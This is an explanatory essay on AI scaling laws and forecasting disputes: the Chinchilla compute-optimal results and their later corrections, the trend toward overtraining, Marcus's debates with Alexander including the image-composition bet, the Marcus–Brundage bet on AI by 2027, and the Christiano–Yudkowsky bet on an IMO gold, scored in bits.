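For Gopher's compute, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule C ≈ 6ND gives:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

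By this rough count, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, but Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. They put Gopher's at 5.8 × 10²³ floating-point operations, or 6.3 × 10²³ by a more detailed count.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 |
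| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 31.5 | 24.5 |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. Its MMLU score also beat the 63.4% that a group of competitive forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, which was still more than a year away. Because Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also cost much less to run.

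The comparison did not perfectly isolate the effect of dividing compute differently. It rested on one large model of each kind, and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Kaplan's formula gives nearly 500 billion parameters for the compute used to train Gopher, so Gopher's size fell between the two rules' recommendations.

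A smaller experiment avoided most of these problems. For 10²¹ training operations, Kaplan's formula gives a model size of 4.7 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's gives 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of roughly each size with the same settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

A language model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns numbers back into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these layers' parameters out of N, their count of a model's parameters, because models of different depths then fell on one curve. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) estimate the number of omitted parameters as 47,491 × N^(1/3).

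| Parameters that Kaplan counted | Vocabulary parameters | Share of the true total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 4.5% |
| 70 billion | 196 million | 0.3% |

Kaplan's group left vocabulary parameters out of its count. In a very small model, doubling the counted parameters increases the true total by much less than a factor of two. The counted size then has to grow faster to bring the same improvement, which raises the exponent. Pearce and Song assumed that Hoffmann's loss formula was true and calculated the exponent Kaplan's group would have measured with such small models and that way of counting. They got 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary.

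Porian, Wortsman and colleagues ran the larger experiment, with more than 900 training runs, for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time. Their starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's raw measurement was 0.88, before an adjustment for batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each change to its weights).

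| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

During the warm-up, the steps of gradient descent start small and grow to full size. Kaplan's group used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models, this was at least as long as the best training run, so they appeared to need more text than they did. Because the estimates for small models were too high, the best amount of text seemed to rise slowly as compute increased, and the best model size seemed to rise quickly. The group also used the same batch size for every model, so the smallest ones got only a few hundred updates.

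Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the exponent but mostly wrong about why Kaplan's differed. They blamed Kaplan's schedule for shrinking the steps again towards the end of training, as researchers usually do. The schedule did this over about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended with steps that were still large. That does raise the loss, but correcting it barely changed the exponent, and Porian and colleagues matched Hoffmann's figure without shrinking the steps at all.

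The two reconciliations attribute different shares of the discrepancy to the vocabulary parameters, partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73 while Porian and colleagues started from the raw figure, and partly because the effect of each correction depends on which ones come before it. Porian's experiments were also far smaller than Hoffmann's. But both reconciliations were done independently of OpenAI and DeepMind, and both gave results close to 0.5. The dispute is settled for a single pass through fresh text with a fixed training budget.

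### The mistake in Hoffmann's formula

Hoffmann's group had made a mistake of its own, in the formula it fitted to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that remains even with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last is the loss added by having too little data. With 6ND fixed, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, enlarging the model slightly would lower the loss by as much as the resulting cut in data would raise it. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.5 when α and β are equal.

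*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann's training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published graph. Hoffmann's formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. Hoffmann's group had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would require some 600,000 training runs.

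The original fit was wrong because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped too early. Hoffmann's group confirmed this. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the printed formula even less accurate. The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.513 and about 20 tokens per parameter, which brings it into line with the group's other two estimates. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later extracted the data from the same graph by another method and got an exponent of about 0.50.

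The corrected formula also shows where Gopher lost.

| Loss above the minimum, E | From limited size | From limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Giving Gopher 17% more data, to make up for the possible difference in compute, would close only about a quarter of the gap.

### Why developers now go far past 20 tokens per parameter

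Developers soon adopted Hoffmann's ratio and then exceeded it by a wide margin. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models.

| Model | Year | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 214 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 1,900 |
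| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 438 |

The figure for Llama 3 8B is based on the 15 trillion training tokens that *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) looked at 257 models. Among those with 1 to 10 billion parameters that use every parameter for every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which only some parameters are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per parameter, but 400 per active parameter. Whether it follows Hoffmann's ratio depends on which parameters one counts. Kaplan's exponent similarly depended on which parameters were counted.

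All of this is consistent with Hoffmann's rule, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. But a company also pays to run the model. Each token the model processes or generates takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model costs less to run. Kaplan and colleagues had already mentioned this advantage in an appendix.

Under the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, but it would then use 70 billion fewer operations for each token it processed. After about 2.5 trillion tokens, the smaller model would have used less compute overall. A popular service can reach that volume, which equals five billion requests of 500 tokens each.

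In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues worked this out more carefully and concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than Hoffmann's rule suggests. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the argument to systems that make several attempts at each question, since each attempt also uses compute.

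This approach has limits. Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of text to model size overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios, so the half-size model would probably need more than 3.6 trillion tokens. Good text is also becoming scarce. Huang and colleagues note that developers now commonly train on their best sources several times, with each repeat helping less than the last.

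Hoffmann's formula may need replacing for the same reason. It adds the loss due to limited size to the loss due to limited data, whereas Kaplan's formula made the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with an interaction like Kaplan's and mostly predicts losses more accurately than Hoffmann's formula. Huang and colleagues likewise found that adding the two terms gave errors about three times as large as those of their own formula, where the loss depends mostly on whichever of size and data is scarcer. Under their formula, a small model already trained on plenty of text would gain little from more. Even so, their fitted values imply that the best model size for a single pass through the data grows as about C^0.53, much closer to Hoffmann's exponent than to Kaplan's.

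## Whether larger models would overcome the failures critics named

Critics who doubted that language models would keep improving as they grew larger often pointed to simple questions that the models got wrong. The best-known critic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University. From 2019, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, collected questions that OpenAI's models answered absurdly. Their opponents replied that the next, larger model would answer them correctly.

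The critics made three claims, which people on both sides often treated as one. The first was that scaling would soon stop producing better models. The second was that the models' absurd answers revealed a lack of understanding that scaling could not fix. The third, and boldest, was that scaling language models alone would never produce general intelligence. A person can hold the third claim without the first, believing that models will improve for decades but never become generally intelligent.

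### Marcus's case

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus treated OpenAI's GPT-2 as an experiment on the old philosophical question of how much a mind can learn from experience. Empiricists such as John Locke think it can learn nearly everything that way, while nativists think it needs inborn structure, such as ways of representing objects, space and time. GPT-2 had almost no such structure built in and learned its 1.5 billion weights from 40 gigabytes of text. It wrote fluently and correctly predicted that someone who grew up in Athens would speak Greek. But when it completed a sentence about adding one trophy to two others, it gave the total as five. On Marcus's pilot benchmark, it was right about 20.6% of the time.

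Marcus concluded that the experiment had failed so far and that it was time to invest in different approaches. He thought it had failed because predicting words is different from working out what a text describes. Someone who reads about four plates with a cookie on each can imagine the plates and count the cookies. GPT-2, which only needed to produce a likely word, answered 24. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, by contrast, thought that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding.

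In his most famous essay, Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is a poor measure of comprehension, and that they are observed trends that might not last. He thought the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". As evidence he cited DeepMind's work on its language model Gopher, where greater size had helped little with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted systems that combine neural networks with symbols, and noted that a purely symbolic program had recently outscored the best neural networks by about three to one at NetHack, a computer game that creates a new dungeon each time it is played.

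Gopher was weak evidence for a limit to what larger models could do, because DeepMind had trained it on too little text for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this with Chinchilla in March 2022.

The essay made Marcus unpopular. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded by wishing for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

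### The case for scale

Scott Alexander answered Marcus in June 2022 with *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that GPT-3, with roughly 100 billion parameters, made fewer mistakes than GPT-2, with roughly one billion. He put the human brain's equivalent at 100 trillion, though he called this estimate irresponsible. He argued that if a network 100,000 times smaller than the brain reasons badly, and one 1,000 times smaller reasons somewhat better, their mistakes hardly prove that a still larger one would fail. He added that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that such models would never solve.

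Alexander also doubted that people have the tidy mental model of the world that Marcus found missing in GPT-3. He suspected that people begin by matching patterns and learn to reason only with effort. When he asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, she got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. A test of one child proves very little, but the comparison shows that silly mistakes can come from a weak ability as well as a missing one.

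Some people on this side were much surer. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind wrote in May 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that only scale now mattered. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that sceptics had said year after year that deep learning would never do some particular thing, and had quickly been proven wrong.

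Alexander gave only a 40% chance that general intelligence would arrive without a further major change of method. He thought it 90% likely to develop from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and 66% likely to do so without anyone deliberately adding the symbolic systems that Marcus wanted. His disagreement with Marcus was therefore narrower than it appears from the slogans on either side.

### The GPT-2 and GPT-3 questions

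OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3 in 2020, so another researcher, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. In the best-known one, a thirsty person with a cold absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published all 157 tests and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the questions to be hard and had dropped any that a game built on GPT-3 answered sensibly. Their results show what kinds of mistake GPT-3 could make, but not how often it made them.

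In June 2022, Alexander tried some of the failed questions on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*.

| Questions retested | Number | Right in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed by GPT-2 | 9 | 5 to 7 |
| Failed by the original GPT-3 | 6 | 4.5 |

Some of the remaining failures depended on wording. One prompt described leaving keys in a pub and going home, and ended "My keys are now". The model continued "in my purse". Although logically odd, this is a reasonable way to continue a story, since people seldom write "now" about keys that haven't moved. When Alexander asked directly where the keys were, the model's answer was that they were on the table in the bar.

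Davis found a flaw in this retest, and Marcus reported it in his reply. Alexander had asked only the questions that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvements but not declines. If a model answers every question correctly half the time, at random, it will get about half of its earlier failures right on a second try without having improved. When Davis ran the full set on the newer version, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

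OpenAI might also have corrected answers to questions that critics had published. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raised this suspicion after a question about Donald Trump's tweets stopped producing varied nonsense and began to get the same sensible answer every time. Alexander had tried a reworded version of each question and found no sign of such corrections. Because OpenAI kept its training data secret, outsiders could not check properly.

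In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected that too. Both men predicted the same results, so GPT-4 could not have settled their argument about understanding.

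Asked in 2022 whether each larger model would avoid the previous one's blunders, Steven Pinker answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it" in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*. He admitted that such networks had already refuted his intuitions about what they could do. But he thought that even complete success would not show that people use language the way GPT-3 does. The same distinction between what a network can do and how people do it had remained after the argument over past tenses.

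Larger models soon handled the individual examples critics had cited, as Marcus had partly expected. He wrote in 2022 that breaking GPT-4 might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one. That is a reasonable point about reliability, but it also means that any single failure is poor evidence of a problem that scaling can't fix.

### The object on a pushed table

Yann LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly mocked Marcus's essay but had his own doubts about language models. He wanted neural networks that learn how the world works by watching it, for instance on video, rather than systems that use symbols.

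In a January 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He argued that this is too obvious for anyone to write down, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a GPT-5000. His example was a better test than most of Marcus's because he gave a reason to expect that greater size wouldn't help.

GPT-4, released in 2023, answered the question correctly. Most of its training text dated from before the interview, so it probably had not memorised LeCun's example. OpenAI had also trained it on images, so its success does not quite prove that text alone is enough. But LeCun's premise was doubtful anyway, because text implies a great deal that nobody states as a general rule. For example, stories in which someone bumps a table and the drinks spill contain much of the relevant physics.

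By 2024 LeCun was emphasising other gaps. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he asks why AI systems can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to load a dishwasher at the first attempt, as a ten-year-old can. These questions concern physical skill and learning speed, so they can't be settled by a model writing a correct sentence about a table.

### The image bet

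A commenter on Alexander's blog gave him a more definite test. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, could draw all the objects in a complicated request but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of the fox the astronaut was holding. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. It is closely related to the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued networks lacked.

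Alexander expected a few months of research to solve most of the problem. The commenter, Vitor, thought that truly solving it was "AI-complete", or as hard as building a general intelligence. They bet $100 on what the best image generator would do on 1 June 2025 with five requests:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
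- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

The model would draw ten pictures for each request. Alexander would win if, for at least three requests, at least one of the ten was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would judge if the bettors disagreed.

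Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three of the prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he counted one as a farmer because it was wearing a hat.

Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI systems, then asked ten of its graders to judge the images. The cat was the only one they clearly accepted. They split five to five over whether a globe on the llama's rear counted as a bell on its tail, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. The company described itself as optimistic about AI and expected models to succeed soon, so it had no obvious reason to be harsh. Alexander withdrew his claim.

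Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the rest of the score.

| Date | Model | Grader | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

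The December 2024 score is the least reliable, because Alexander couldn't reach Surge AI's head to confirm it. He let the bet run to its deadline.

The terms were generous to him. If a model draws each scene correctly once in ten tries on average, and its tries are independent, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten pictures right for a given request and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five requests. If it is right once in five tries, its chance of passing at least three rises to 99%. A narrow win would therefore have shown only that the model sometimes got such scenes right. The actual result was stronger, because 4o got all five right on the first try. A model that was right once in five tries would do that about once in 3,000 attempts.

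### Why Marcus was not persuaded

Marcus had objected to the test from the start. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds* (2022), he said that five requests were far too few, and that Alexander had run them through several models and announced the best result. He preferred Winoground, a benchmark of 1,600 items in which a model must match two pictures to two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "plants around a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb around plants". People got about 90% right, and no model tested did much better than chance.

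His complaint about sample size was sound, but comparing Imagen's three passes to coin flips was misleading, because a picture rarely shows a cat in a top hat by luck. The complaint about choosing the best model matters less for the bet, since the terms allowed that choice.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that 4o had mastered compositionality. The five requests had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. Within minutes he had found new requests that 4o failed. It got all four attempts wrong when asked for five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.

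Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus also reported that 4o correctly drew a new scene of his own, in which a scientist at a nightclub balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Alexander reported that 4o couldn't get it quite right when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, while Marcus took such failures as a sign that the ability is missing.

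The bet is settled, since the agreed judge ruled and even Marcus accepted the result. The result refutes the idea that scenes of this difficulty require general intelligence. It doesn't show that models have solved compositionality, and neither man has said how complicated a request a model must handle to count as having solved it. Marcus made a new prediction that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

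The bet also does not show that scale was responsible, because the design changed as well as the size. DALL-E 2 was a separate image generator that turned random noise into a picture. OpenAI built 4o's image generation into the language model itself.

### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

The same problem affects nearly every comparison after 2024. Developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and gave them tools for tasks such as searching the web and running code. If a 2026 model answers a question that GPT-3 failed, any of these changes may be the reason.

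OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5 help a little to separate the effects. The model, released in February 2025, was the company's largest, and most of its improvement came from more pretraining, the older kind of training.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), % correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.5, larger | 36.7 |
| o3-mini, a small reasoning model | 87.3 |

Scaling was still producing large gains nearly three years after Marcus wrote about a wall, so he was wrong if he meant that those gains would soon stop. But on this test, training a small model to reason produced a far larger gain, which gave developers good reason to invest in such training.

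Marcus read the change as a concession. In his 2025 article, he cited Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who had said that scaling laws were not physical laws and had called extra reasoning time the next thing to scale up. He also cited Grok 3, which still invented an earthquake in Montana even though Elon Musk's company had trained it with 15 times the compute of its predecessor. Marcus expected longer reasoning to help mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate endless training material because it can check the answers. Later that year, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he said that the field's largest conference had vindicated him.

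Supporters of scale can reply that the new methods work on large networks and improve with more compute. Nobody had to write rules for reasoning into the network. Alexander's forecasts had explicitly allowed for new methods, as long as they were not the symbolic additions Marcus wanted.

Tools make it harder to say who was right about those additions. In 2022 Marcus counted DeepMind's Go program as a hybrid because it combined a neural network with symbolic search. By that standard, a language model that writes a program and runs it is a hybrid too. His opponents could fairly object that the model learned to use the tool through training, and that a standard this broad would count almost any useful system as a success for symbolic methods.

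The claim that scaling alone will never be enough is now nearly impossible to test. Someone would have to train a far larger model on text, without reinforcement learning or tools, and see whether it became generally intelligent. No company has a commercial reason to pay for that when cheaper methods work better, and even a failure would show only that a model of that size was too small. The dispute over scale alone has been superseded, but there is a separate bet on the broader question of when AI will match people at most intellectual work.

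### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, they list ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. But both men promised to donate their stakes whatever the outcome, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes.

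A panel acceptable to both men will judge. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems, and each task must take only modest resources, such as a million dollars of compute and ten weeks of one person's work. The two men left out physical tasks and agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

No panel has ruled yet, so the right-hand column is only an estimate.

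| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Probably within reach |
| Do the same for a new novel | Probably within reach |
| Write good obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts | Depends on reliability |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Strong evidence of success |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Depends on reliability |
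| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Depends on reliability |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No clear example |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | No clear example |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries with little human help | Arguable |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Strong evidence of success |

The evidence on proofs is the most impressive. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But the bet requires AI to succeed on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas, using mathematics already in computer-checked libraries or easily added to them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI that month, is the best candidate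 for a discovery of the highest rank, but the judges would have to decide how much people contributed and whether mathematics counts as science.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that, by the end of the year, an AI without special training would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 was nearly perfect, which is good evidence for this forecast, though commercial video games are longer and more complicated.

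Programming shows why reliability could decide the bet. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but it solved only four of them reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on easily checked tasks that take people years, but 90% of the time only on tasks that take hours or days. If a judge takes "bug-free" literally, the 90% forecast is the relevant one.

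If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs AI to succeed at all eight of the other tasks. In three of those, a single invented fact, fictitious court case or overlooked bug could count as failure, and Marcus has complained about similar errors since GPT-2.

A win for Brundage would not show that scale alone was enough, because the terms allow any method, including the hybrid systems that Marcus recommends. The judges may take months to decide, so the result might not come until well into 2028.

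## When AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of advanced AI, publicly estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students, by a deadline in 2025. Marcus and Brundage's later bet is still open, but in this case the forecaster who gave the lower odds has conceded. Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the IMO question because they couldn't find a way to test a much larger disagreement directly.

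### The search for a question

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI eventually to surpass people by a wide margin, but they disagreed about the years leading up to that. Christiano expected gradual change, with weaker systems transforming the economy well before the most powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky thought the change could be abrupt, which researchers call a hard takeoff. In September 2021 they discussed Christiano's 2018 essay on the subject, and they kept arguing for months.

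Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a near-term event on which their odds clearly differed. Yudkowsky named some things he thought likelier in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling over a four-year period before AI ended the world. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion either. He would have bet on the doubling, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended.

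Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs might improve suddenly, as Go programs had. Christiano's first guess was that an AI had about a 1% chance of winning gold by 2024. He then considered how a very good theorem-proving program would have done at ten recent Olympiads. He thought four were probably out of reach, four were tough but possible, and two looked winnable, partly because four correct solutions out of six are sometimes enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8% for a gold between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" after hearing that the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 8%. The typical entrant in a 2022 forecasting tournament also thought a gold by 2025 was unlikely.

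### What would count as a gold

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. No money was at stake. An AI had to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and its developers had to build it before that year's contest so that it could not train on the problems. The AI also had to keep to the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours for each day's three problems.

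Most of these conditions came from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing public challenge to AI developers. The two men dropped its requirement that developers publish the program before the contest, because neither wanted the result to depend on whether a company kept its program secret.

Christiano gave more detail in a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but only complete solutions would count. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself. A company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

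It remained unclear whether Yudkowsky's prediction covered a system built after the July contest, because he had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until December. He wrote that if Yudkowsky had meant that version, they had been predicting different events.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the same contests. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 in years when the subjects made problem 6 likely to be easier for a machine. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this outcome.

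### Scoring the forecasts in bits

The usual way to compare two such forecasts is by the probability each person gave to what happened. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how far the result should shift an observer's trust from one forecaster to the other. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is a score in bits, so one bit means that the winner gave the outcome twice the probability that the loser did. Using logarithms allows scores from separate forecasts to be added.

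| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano |

An observer who trusts Yudkowsky and Christiano equally at the start should split that trust 67% to 33% in Yudkowsky's favour after a gold, but only 52% to 48% in Christiano's favour if there is no gold. The second shift is smaller because both men thought a gold unlikely, and a forecaster gets little credit for predicting that an unlikely event won't happen.

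Even the full bit is modest evidence. If Yudkowsky's 16% was the right probability, his average gain from a forecast like this was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. He would need around twenty independent forecasts like it to expect a lead of one bit. Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better than a single question.

The score also doesn't measure how good a forecaster's reasons were. One reader of Christiano's post put the chance at 30% and scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky. When asked to explain the estimate, the reader could offer only an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought.

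### What each man said a gold would mean

Christiano wrote beforehand how an AI winning gold would change his views. His probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would also suspect that he was generally too confident about the future. Yudkowsky called fast progress on the Olympiad a sign of the kind of world he expected, but he didn't say how much it should change people's views.

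The increase from 25% to 40% doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so it also takes exactly one bit of evidence. The increase from 30% to 50% takes slightly more. But if a gold had only an 8% chance and would have raised the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, the absence of a gold should have lowered it only to about 28%. Either way, Christiano would have remained far from certain about takeoff.

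He also gave good reasons why the result would be weak evidence about the larger dispute. He had never worked on theorem proving, so the forecast mainly tested his intuition about an unfamiliar field. Little money had gone into that field, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His view that progress is continuous applied to crowded, economically important areas, so a surprise in a neglected one would not contradict it. Given these reasons, his planned 20-point increase in his probability of a hard takeoff looks larger than the result justified.

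A gold medal was also a noisy measure of mathematical ability. A former Olympiad silver medallist, who had helped to judge a similar contest, told Christiano in a reply that some kinds of problem are hard for people but easy for a specialised program. In 2015, the five easiest problems included two in geometry, one about whole-number solutions to an equation and one about an unknown function. A program built for such problems might have scored 35 points out of 42 that year without coming close to solving the hardest one. Christiano agreed that this was quite plausible, and it was one reason he thought an AI was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem.

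### July 2025

Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when its systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, but they took longer than contestants are allowed. They solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which was the hardest that year under Christiano's rule because it was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was in algebra.

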